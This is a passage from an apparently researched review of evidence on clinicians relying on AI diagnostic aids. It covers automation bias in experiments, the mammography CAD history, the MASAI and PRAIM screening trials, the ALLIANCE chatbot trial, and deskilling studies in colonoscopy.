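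These averages cover all six cases, but the recommendations contained errors in only three. If those errors had no effect on the other three cases, the adjusted loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. The loss was probably larger for physicians who read the recommendations, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

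In Qazi's trial, a 20-hour course did not make physicians immune to flawed recommendations from ChatGPT. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have alone.

A doctor might also learn from experience that a program is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. The physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally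 well in both groups.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct effectiveness score for both groups was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct score was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
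| Effective drug: judged effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians' own choices made the false label look true. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 patients would recover in the first group and 14 in the second. To see that the label was wrong, a physician had to compare recovery rates among just the treated patients in each group. With 27 and 17 patients, those rates would often differ by 10 percentage points or more by chance.

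Physicians scored the useless drug much higher than chance can explain. A physician who subtracted one recovery rate from the other, and answered 0 whenever the result was negative, would give an average score of about 7 or 8 by chance. The actual averages were 67.6 and, for patients in whom the AI's label predicted a poor response, 47.2. The label accounts for the gap of about 20 points between the groups. The rest of the overestimate comes from a more general mistake, crediting a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

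Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have reasonably assumed somebody had validated the AI, since nobody told them otherwise. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. That could justify giving fewer doses to the "less sensitive" patients at first, but the physicians still believed in the difference after 60 results.

### Experience helps some readers

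Most of these experiments suggest that experienced clinicians resist wrong readings better than less experienced ones, though seldom completely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, both with and without AI marks, some of which were false alarms. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 21 clinicians with software that highlights signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis.

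| Experiment and measure | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: right category despite a wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Aneurysm scans with false alarms: judged unremarkable, first without AI and then with it | 19, then 7, of 30 | 19, then 19, of 30 |
| Gaube and colleagues: physicians who were wrong every time the advice was wrong | 42% | 28% |
| Leroy and colleagues: right diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

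The last row shows why the smaller studies' results call for caution. Leroy and colleagues report that when the software was wrong, trainees had 0% accuracy and clinicians who had finished their training had 66.67%. The percentages they give for each group and for all 42 assisted decisions fit only if trainees made 4 decisions with wrong software readings and trained clinicians made 6, far too few to estimate either rate. The aneurysm study had only three readers at each level.

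Experience also doesn't guarantee a smaller effect. In Küper's study, the AI's effect on accuracy did not differ significantly between early-career and more experienced dermatologists. The breast screening readers were all fairly experienced, and their accuracy still fell by more than 30 points on the cancers that Lunit missed.

Clinicians' confidence does not reliably predict who will be misled, because its link to reliance on the AI depends on when researchers measure it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that pathologists who were confident in their own earlier answer relied slightly less on the AI, while those who were confident after seeing the AI's answer relied on it more. The later confidence may simply come from having agreed with the AI.

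### Ten seconds per image

Rosbach's team also tested the effect of time pressure. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of cancerous cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when the sample contains too few tumour cells. The test that the researchers used as their example requires at least 25%. If an expert overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test a poor sample and wrongly conclude that a mutation is absent.

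The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a working AI. In each round, they judged half of the images with a ten-second countdown. The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The researchers counted a change as harmful when an estimate moved from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong side after the AI gave a wrong estimate. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. Another 29 changed from a wrong answer to a correct one that the AI supported.

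The 7% is calculated over all the images, including those the AI got right, where this kind of mistake was impossible. It therefore understates how often the experts accepted the AI's errors. Suppose the AI was wrong on 5 of the 20 images, and the experts had judged 80% of those correctly on their own. They would then have had 112 opportunities to change a correct judgment to a wrong one, and would have done so in 34% of them.

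However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Visual estimates of the percentage of tumour cells vary a lot, and an expert who says 23% one day may say 27% two weeks later. A third round without the AI would have shown how often experts change their estimates without it.

Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, as there were 19 both with and without the countdown. The changed estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe automation bias, but with only 19 estimates in each group and a wide spread in both, the difference could easily be due to chance.

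There is better evidence that the experts relied on the AI more when they were short of time. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw 40% from the AI would typically settle near 30%, which is over the threshold.

Moving halfway can be reasonable, since the average of two estimates is usually better than either if they are about equally good and their errors are independent. But the experts also moved toward the AI's poor estimates, though less far. The ten-second countdown is a crude imitation of a busy clinic, where doctors can usually spend longer on a difficult case by hurrying through the easy ones.

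### False alarms and false reassurance

The breast screening readers reacted very differently to the AI's two kinds of mistake. On 14 healthy mammograms that Lunit had marked as suspicious, they were more accurate with the AI, correctly clearing a median of 39%, compared with 21% when working alone. This fits the earlier argument that clinicians find it easier to dismiss a false flag than to search for something the program did not mark.

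Lunit's display may also have helped, because it showed a score next to every region that reached 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI. The researchers counted these marks as false alarms, yet a reader could reasonably find scores of 10 or 35 reassuring.

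Both results could occur if the readers recalled fewer women in the second round for any reason. They would then miss more of the cancers that Lunit missed and also clear more healthy mammograms. The experiment can't rule this out because everyone worked alone first and with the AI second, with no comparison group that read the mammograms twice without the AI.

False alarms can mislead inexperienced readers. Those reading the brain scans judged 19 of 30 unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when it raised a false alarm. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more dangerous than it was. A beginner may not know the harmless variations in arteries well enough to dismiss a mark on one.

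### Would a colleague's mistake have the same effect?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning and error, object to the usual interpretation of these experiments. They argue that a drop in accuracy need not show any special trust in machines, because wrong information misleads clinicians whatever its source. A referral letter that names the wrong disease might mislead a radiologist as much as a wrong AI reading.

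This objection is harder to answer because studies usually count any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with residents in breast imaging, counts errors this way. Some residents would have given the same wrong answer without the suggestion, as a third of the residents did in the heart-tracing experiment by Tsai's team.

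To settle whether a false reading misleads clinicians more when they believe it came from an AI, researchers would need to assign clinicians at random to three groups that judge the same cases. The first group would see a false reading attributed to an AI, the second would see the same words attributed to a human colleague with the same stated accuracy, and the third would see no reading. Suppose the groups diagnosed 40%, 42% and 60% of the cases correctly. The false reading attributed to an AI would have lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, of which only 2 came from believing that an AI produced it.

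Gaube and colleagues tested the first two of these groups. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Compared with correct advice, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 points among radiologists and 38 among the other doctors. The stated source made no significant difference in either group.

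This is the most direct evidence on the objection, and it supports Zwaan and her colleagues. However, the label could still have a modest effect, because the result among non-radiologists is compatible with odds of a correct diagnosis nearly twice as high under one label as under the other. The experiment also predates the spread of chatbots, and doctors may defer to AI more readily now. It had no group without advice, so it can't show how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy. Gaube's team later used the same two labels in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, but gave only correct advice. None of the experiments described here had one group given wrong advice labelled as AI, another given wrong advice labelled as human, and a third given no advice.

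The other evidence is less direct and mixed. Before testing physicians, Vinas's team gave members of the public the same task without saying that the labels came from an AI, and the labels misled them in the same way. This suggests that the labels could mislead people even without the mention of AI, although the two groups differed in other ways too. Rosbach and colleagues, though, note that people typically move about 30% of the way toward another person's advice, whereas their pathologists moved about halfway toward the AI's. Pathologists judging cells are hard to compare with members of the public taking advice on other questions.

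Clinicians' stated opinions of AI also predict little about how they will use it. Gaube's radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it just as often. Vinas's physicians relied on the labels about as much whether or not they rated the AI as reliable. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small 2026 study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

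The objection mainly affects which remedy to choose. If clinicians trust machines too much, a hospital should teach them about the machines' errors. If any plausible suggestion misleads them, it would make more sense to have them commit to their own opinion before they see a suggestion. A missed cancer harms the patient equally under either explanation. But a doctor's mistaken remark usually affects one patient, whereas a faulty program can give the same wrong reading in every hospital that uses it.

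### When clinicians reject correct advice

Clinicians can lose more correct diagnoses by ignoring a program that is right than by trusting one that is wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, Maron and colleagues (2020) asked dermatologists to classify images of possible melanomas before and after seeing a program's answer. The table shows how often the program was right, and how often the dermatologists were right before they saw its answer.

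| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right | 55% | 10% |
| Dermatologist wrong | 27% | 8% |

The program was right on 82% of the images and the dermatologists on 65%. When the program was right and the dermatologist wrong, the dermatologist switched to the correct answer only 46% of the time. These switches added about 12 percentage points to the dermatologists' accuracy, and switching every time would have added nearly 15 more. Following the program's mistakes could have lowered their accuracy by at most 10 points, so they would have been slightly more accurate with the program even if they had accepted all of its mistakes.

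That arithmetic treats every wrong answer as equally bad. If the program's 10% were mostly missed melanomas and the dermatologists' 27% were mostly unnecessary biopsies, rejecting the program's advice might be safer. The dermatologists also couldn't know during the test that the program was right more often than they were.

A chatbot trial shows the same missed opportunity, though the reason is less clear. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that physicians scored 76% with access and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model scored 92% on its own. Some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions, and others may never have received them, because physicians had to write their own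 instructions for the model, whereas the researchers wrote the instructions when it worked alone.

These results have led some writers to ask whether doctors improve on a good program at all. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a *JAMA* essay arguing that where AI alone consistently outperforms people, it also outperforms people and AI together. That can happen when clinicians overrule correct readings more often than they catch wrong ones. But a program that is better on average may still be unreliable for some groups of patients, which would be a good reason to keep the clinician.

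Encouraging clinicians to trust AI more would lead them to accept more wrong readings, while encouraging them to trust it less would lead them to reject more correct ones. In Maron's experiment, a dermatologist who always followed the program would have been right 82% of the time. One who always knew whether to believe the program or their own judgment would have been right 92% of the time, since both were wrong on only 8% of the images. Trials of remedies have to show that clinicians become better at telling correct readings from wrong ones. If a trial included only wrong readings, a general rise in suspicion could look like success.

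### How far the results apply to a clinic

Errors were far more common in these experiments than in a service like DERM, where about 1 in 200 benign readings misses a known cancer. Suggestions were wrong for 30% of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's experiment, a quarter of Gaube's X-rays and half of the cases that Qazi's treatment group received. Lunit had misread nearly half of the 60 mammograms in the breast screening experiment. Researchers include this many errors because an experiment with one error in 200 readings would need thousands of cases to measure how clinicians respond to errors.

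Experiments with many wrong readings, such as the heart-tracing experiment where half of the diagnoses were wrong, probably make participants more suspicious than they would be at work. In a clinic they might accept a larger share of the wrong readings, but they would see far fewer of them. If 5 readings in 1,000 are wrong, clinicians who accept all 5 lose at most 5 correct diagnoses. They would make up that loss if the other 995 readings raised their accuracy on those cases by about half a percentage point.

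The mix of patients is also artificial. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms that radiologists read showed cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists find cancer in well under 1 woman in 100. A reader who expects cancer in every second case may search harder after a reassuring AI result than one who has seen only healthy mammograms all morning.

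Invented errors may also differ from real ones. Dratsch's team could assign a wrong category to a mammogram that a real program would have read correctly, and such a mistake might be unusually easy to notice. Real programs tend to fail on difficult cases, where the clinician is also less sure. Taib's and Rosbach's teams avoided this problem by using mistakes made by working programs, but Rosbach's pathologists judged small image patches without the patient's history or other tests.

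No patient depended on the answers in any of these experiments, so participants may have checked less carefully than they would have for a real patient. They also usually couldn't examine the patient, order another scan or ask a colleague. Sánchez, who reviewed nine main studies of clinicians and AI, considers the evidence of harm weaker than the evidence of benefit, partly because it comes mostly from small or simulated studies, whereas randomised trials with real patients have measured the benefits in breast screening and colonoscopy. Researchers can't ethically plant false readings in a real patient's care, so in a working clinic they have to wait for the AI to make a mistake and then find out which clinicians noticed.

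## Mammography and colonoscopy: trials and observation in working clinics

Breast screening has the longest record of clinicians reading images with software in ordinary practice. In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammography, which marked suspicious spots on the image. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for CAD a few years later. By 2008 radiologists used it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

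### CAD promised more than it delivered

In a study published in 2000, Linda Warren Burhenne and colleagues collected 115 cancers that radiologists could have caught on an earlier mammogram. CAD marked 89 of them, or 77%. It would prevent three quarters of such misses only if radiologists acted on every correct mark. If the software also makes two false marks per woman, a radiologist who reads 1,000 women's mammograms sees about 2,000 false marks and only a handful of cancers, and soon learns to dismiss marks.

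A year later, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey reported on 12,860 screening mammograms that radiologists read first without CAD and then with it. The second reading raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49. But CAD could only add recalls, since radiologists did not drop a suspicion when the software left the spot unmarked. The study also had no comparison group that read without CAD, so it could not show whether radiologists read less carefully the first time because they knew they would see the marks afterward.

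In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues analyzed 429,345 mammograms from ordinary practice at 43 American clinics. Seven of the clinics introduced CAD during the study. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, and biopsies rose by almost 20%. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could be due to chance.

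Some radiologists replied that the clinics were still learning to use the software. Constance Lehman and colleagues answered much of that objection in 2015 with a study of 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, four fifths of them read with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found about 4 cancers per 1,000 women either way. More worryingly, 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Because each radiologist was compared with themselves, differences in skill between radiologists cannot explain the gap, but differences between the clinics where they did and did not use CAD could.

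Over-trust is a plausible reason, but the registry data could not be used to test it because they did not show which cancers CAD had marked. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues in London had already tested it in a 2004 experiment. Twenty British film readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with CAD's marks, and 19 other readers judged the same sets without them. Half of the sets showed cancer, and the researchers had chosen an unusually large share of cancers that CAD got wrong. In the cancer cases where CAD had marked nothing, readers who saw its output found about 21% of the cancers, compared with about 46% for readers who did not. The two groups took part in separate studies, so the readers may have differed in skill, but such a large gap is hard to explain by skill.

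In 2013 the same group reanalysed an earlier British trial in which CAD had made no difference on average. They estimated that CAD slightly helped the 44 weaker readers detect easy cancers, but lowered the six best readers' sensitivity for difficult cancers by about 14 percentage points.

CAD did better when it replaced a human reader. Two readers normally judge each mammogram in Britain. Fiona Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2008 that two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, while one reader with CAD found 198 and recalled slightly more women. CAD only had to be as useful as a second reader in the British trial, whereas the American clinics had mostly added it to a single reader, so it had to improve on that reader's work.

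### The Swedish randomised trial

The Swedish MASAI trial is the best test so far of whether AI can safely take over part of the second reader's work. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. After each woman had her mammogram, a computer randomly assigned it to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with an AI program called Transpara. Sixteen radiologists read for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

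Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the program's marks on the image stayed hidden until they finished their own reading. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

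Transpara gave 7.2% of the mammograms a score of 10, so nearly all the women had one human reader instead of two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table combines the two reports and includes interval cancer counts calculated from the published rates.

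| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the AI found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept using the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the result narrowly met that standard.

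The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because the trial counted a cancer only if screening found it or it surfaced within about two years. By that count, there were 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have produced groups with about the same number of tumours, so most of the 65 extra cancers were probably tumours that would have surfaced after more than two years, or never. Finding the slower tumours early may save lives, but finding those that would never have surfaced leads to unnecessary treatment. The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring, because 53 of the 76 extra cancers found at screening were invasive and the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers than the other. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

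The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk 1%, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them, so they were clearly willing to reject the program's warnings. Their response to low scores is harder to judge. Hernström and colleagues displayed the scores deliberately, hoping for a "beneficial bias" in which readers would search harder when the score was high and raise fewer false alarms when it was low. But a reader who relaxes at a low score is also more likely to miss a cancer that the program has underrated. In this trial the benefit outweighed the harm from such misses, but the published totals do not show how large that harm was.

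Studies that hide the AI's result from radiologists avoid this problem, but the gains have been smaller. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, also from Sweden, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from showing radiologists the AI's output during the reading, or from different software.

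Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) reports that AI increased detection by 10.4% in a British evaluation that year and could cut staff workload by more than 30%. The research team included staff from the AI's developer.

### German radiologists who chose when to use AI

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, shows more of what radiologists do with the AI's output. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) evaluated a program made by the Berlin company Vara, which employed some of the researchers. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The program tagged 57% of mammograms "normal" and flagged about 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious mammogram harmless,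 a warning showed the location of the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to reconsider.

The radiologists chose whether to open each mammogram in the AI software. Some used it to read the mammograms the AI had tagged normal and switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software could enlarge all four images at once. This put fewer women with cancer in the AI group, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis. They gave the most weight to pairs of radiologists who used both kinds of software about equally, and adjusted for whether the AI had tagged each mammogram normal.

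After these adjustments, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval, 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women in both groups. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the difference depends on the statistical model. The researchers checked the result in several ways and got similar answers, but MASAI is still stronger evidence because it assigned women at random.

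The AI's warnings led directly to some of the extra diagnoses. Warnings appeared for 2,233 mammograms in the AI group, and radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them. They then recalled 541 women, 204 of whom had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

The radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. If 5% did, the radiologists rejected about 58 correct warnings.

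### How a good total can hide over-trust

Radiologists using AI can find more cancers overall without catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the program flags 85 of them and calls the other 15 normal. Radiologists who would have found fewer than 85 on their own could find more by confirming every flagged cancer, even if they missed all 15 of the others.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
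|---|---|---|
| 85 cancers the program flags | 68 | 81 |
| 15 cancers the program calls normal | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 75 | 85 |

With AI, screening finds 10 more cancers overall, yet radiologists miss 3 that they would have found without it. A trial that reports only the total would not show those 3 missed cancers.

PRAIM offers a rare chance to look for this effect in real patients, because the software also scored the mammograms in the group without AI, but radiologists did not see the results. Among the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal in the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers, or 13 per 100,000. Among the 107,164 that the software would have tagged normal in the other group, they found 25, or 23 per 100,000. At that rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers among the mammograms tagged normal in the AI group, instead of 20.

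This is consistent with over-trust, but there are other explanations. The difference is only slightly larger than chance would easily produce. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a "normal" mammogram may also have switched to the old software to discuss it with colleagues, which would move the cancer to the other group. Radiologists in the AI group sent about 5% of the "normal" mammograms to a joint discussion, the same share as in the other group, so they were evidently still looking for problems. Even if over-trust accounted for all 16 missing cancers, the warnings led to the diagnosis of 204.

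In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or warning. This difference does not establish whether they relied too much on the tag, because healthy mammograms should take less time anyway when there is nothing to describe. Researchers would need to compare reading times for similar mammograms with the tag visible and hidden, but they could measure reading time only in the AI software.

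Researchers could measure this most directly by running the AI afterwards on the mammograms of a randomised trial's comparison group, as PRAIM did automatically for its own comparison group. They could then take the cancers that the AI scored low in both groups, including those diagnosed later, and compare how many the radiologists in each group found. Random assignment would remove the problem of radiologists choosing their software. MASAI did not run the AI on its comparison group during the trial, but the stored images should make it possible later.

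Experts could also reread the original mammograms of women with interval cancers, without knowing which group each woman was in. Over-trust could have contributed only to misses of cancers that were visible at screening, and many were not. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, examined 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme and judged that radiologists had potentially missed 37 (31%). The radiologists who reread the images saw no sign of cancer in the other 82.

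Even a trial as large as MASAI contains few cancers that the AI scored low but a radiologist could have seen. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, found that about 55% of interval cancers scored below the AI's top score of 10. If 31% of those were visible at screening, the 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group would include about 14 that the AI scored below 10 and a radiologist could have seen. Over-trust would have to roughly double that number before researchers could distinguish the effect from chance. Pooling several trials would help them detect a smaller increase.

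### Software that made doctors faster but no more accurate

In breast screening, radiologists search images for one disease. The ALLIANCE trial tested a different use of AI, in which doctors diagnosed an unfamiliar illness from a written description. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues posted the original paper on the medRxiv server at the end of August 2026, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

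A trial tested Prof. Valmed, a medical chatbot certified in Europe as a diagnostic aid. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, each diagnosed three cases drawn from published reports. The cases were Cogan syndrome (an inflammation of the eyes and inner ears), dermatomyositis (an inflammation of muscle and skin) and familial Mediterranean fever. Each physician gave an initial diagnosis, then a second after consulting either Prof. Valmed or other sources. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, the comparison group could use anything except large language models.

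| | With Prof. Valmed | With other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first choice, before consulting | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first choice, after consulting | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The physicians with Prof. Valmed were as accurate in less than half the time, which would be a benefit in a busy clinic. One group gave 42 correct answers out of 126 and the other gave 42 out of 120, so the trial can't rule out a gain or loss in accuracy of about 10 percentage points. The higher figure for three suggestions could also be due to chance.

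Working alone, Prof. Valmed put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of attempts, the same rate as the physicians who used it, as we would expect if they mostly adopted its first suggestion. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also found that physicians often relied on the program too much and rarely too little. But the physicians and the program could have had the same average without giving the same answers, and because the study covered only three diseases, all unusual, one case on which the program did badly could account for much of the result.

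Yesil Science warns that such tools could produce a system of "rapid, highly confident errors". The trial only partly supports this. Physicians using Prof. Valmed were 57% confident on average and right 33% of the time, but the comparison group was also overconfident, and the two groups' confidence did not differ significantly. Consulting any source seems to have raised confidence more than accuracy. No patient depended on the answers, as in most of the experiments with wrong readings.

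### Colonoscopy after AI arrived

Regular use of AI could also weaken clinicians' ability to work without it, an effect known as deskilling. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The AI draws a box around possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

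Randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy have found clear gains. Sánchez cites one with 685 patients, in which the adenoma detection rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it, mostly because doctors using AI found more small adenomas. But several observational studies of ordinary practice found no improvement.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The equipment then switched the AI on or off automatically depending on the date, so the researchers could compare the doctors' colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived with those they performed on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

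| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who had grown used to the AI were less motivated and focused without it.

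If that is right, randomised trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI could exaggerate its benefit, because the AI may have lowered the doctors' unaided detection rate. After the AI arrived, detection was 22.4% without it and 25.3% with it, but even the higher rate was no improvement on the period before.

Another possible explanation for the fall in detection is a change in the patients, which would lower the rates both with and without AI. The bottom row of the table shows that detection was also lower than before when the AI was on, although that smaller drop could be due to chance. Deskilling alone would explain this drop only if the AI failed to make up for the doctors' reduced attention. If the AI raised detection by about a fifth, as a randomised trial of the same device found, the 25.3% detection rate with AI would correspond to about 21% without it, which is close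 to the 22.4% that the doctors achieved. On that assumption, the figures can be explained without deskilling.

The mix of patients may well have changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, midway through, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues that this increase in work could have left doctors tired or short of time. That is possible, but the study did not count screening examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. A change in the mix of patients seems a stronger objection, because the researchers adjusted for age only as under or over 60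 and did not know why 37% of the patients had come.

They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether the doctors were rushing or paying less attention. Detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest initial rate, but hardly changed at another. An unusually good three months at one centre would produce a fall like that without any loss of skill. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so if they did miss more growths, most were probably less dangerous ones.

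Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may instead have changed their habits. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study of the same title. They use the term for a shift in which doctors let the AI spot growths and concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this harmless unless doctors can no longer manage when the AI is absent or wrong.

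In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori accepted that the study could only suggest a hypothesis. They cited similar findings in aviation, where pilots' manual skills had declined with heavy use of automation, and an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. They called for trials to test whether the effect was real.

### No lasting loss in Norway

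*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) did not find the effect. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

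| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided performance changed detectably. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times as high after using AI as before (95% confidence interval, 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent figure in Poland, 0.69, is below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size is unlikely in Norway.

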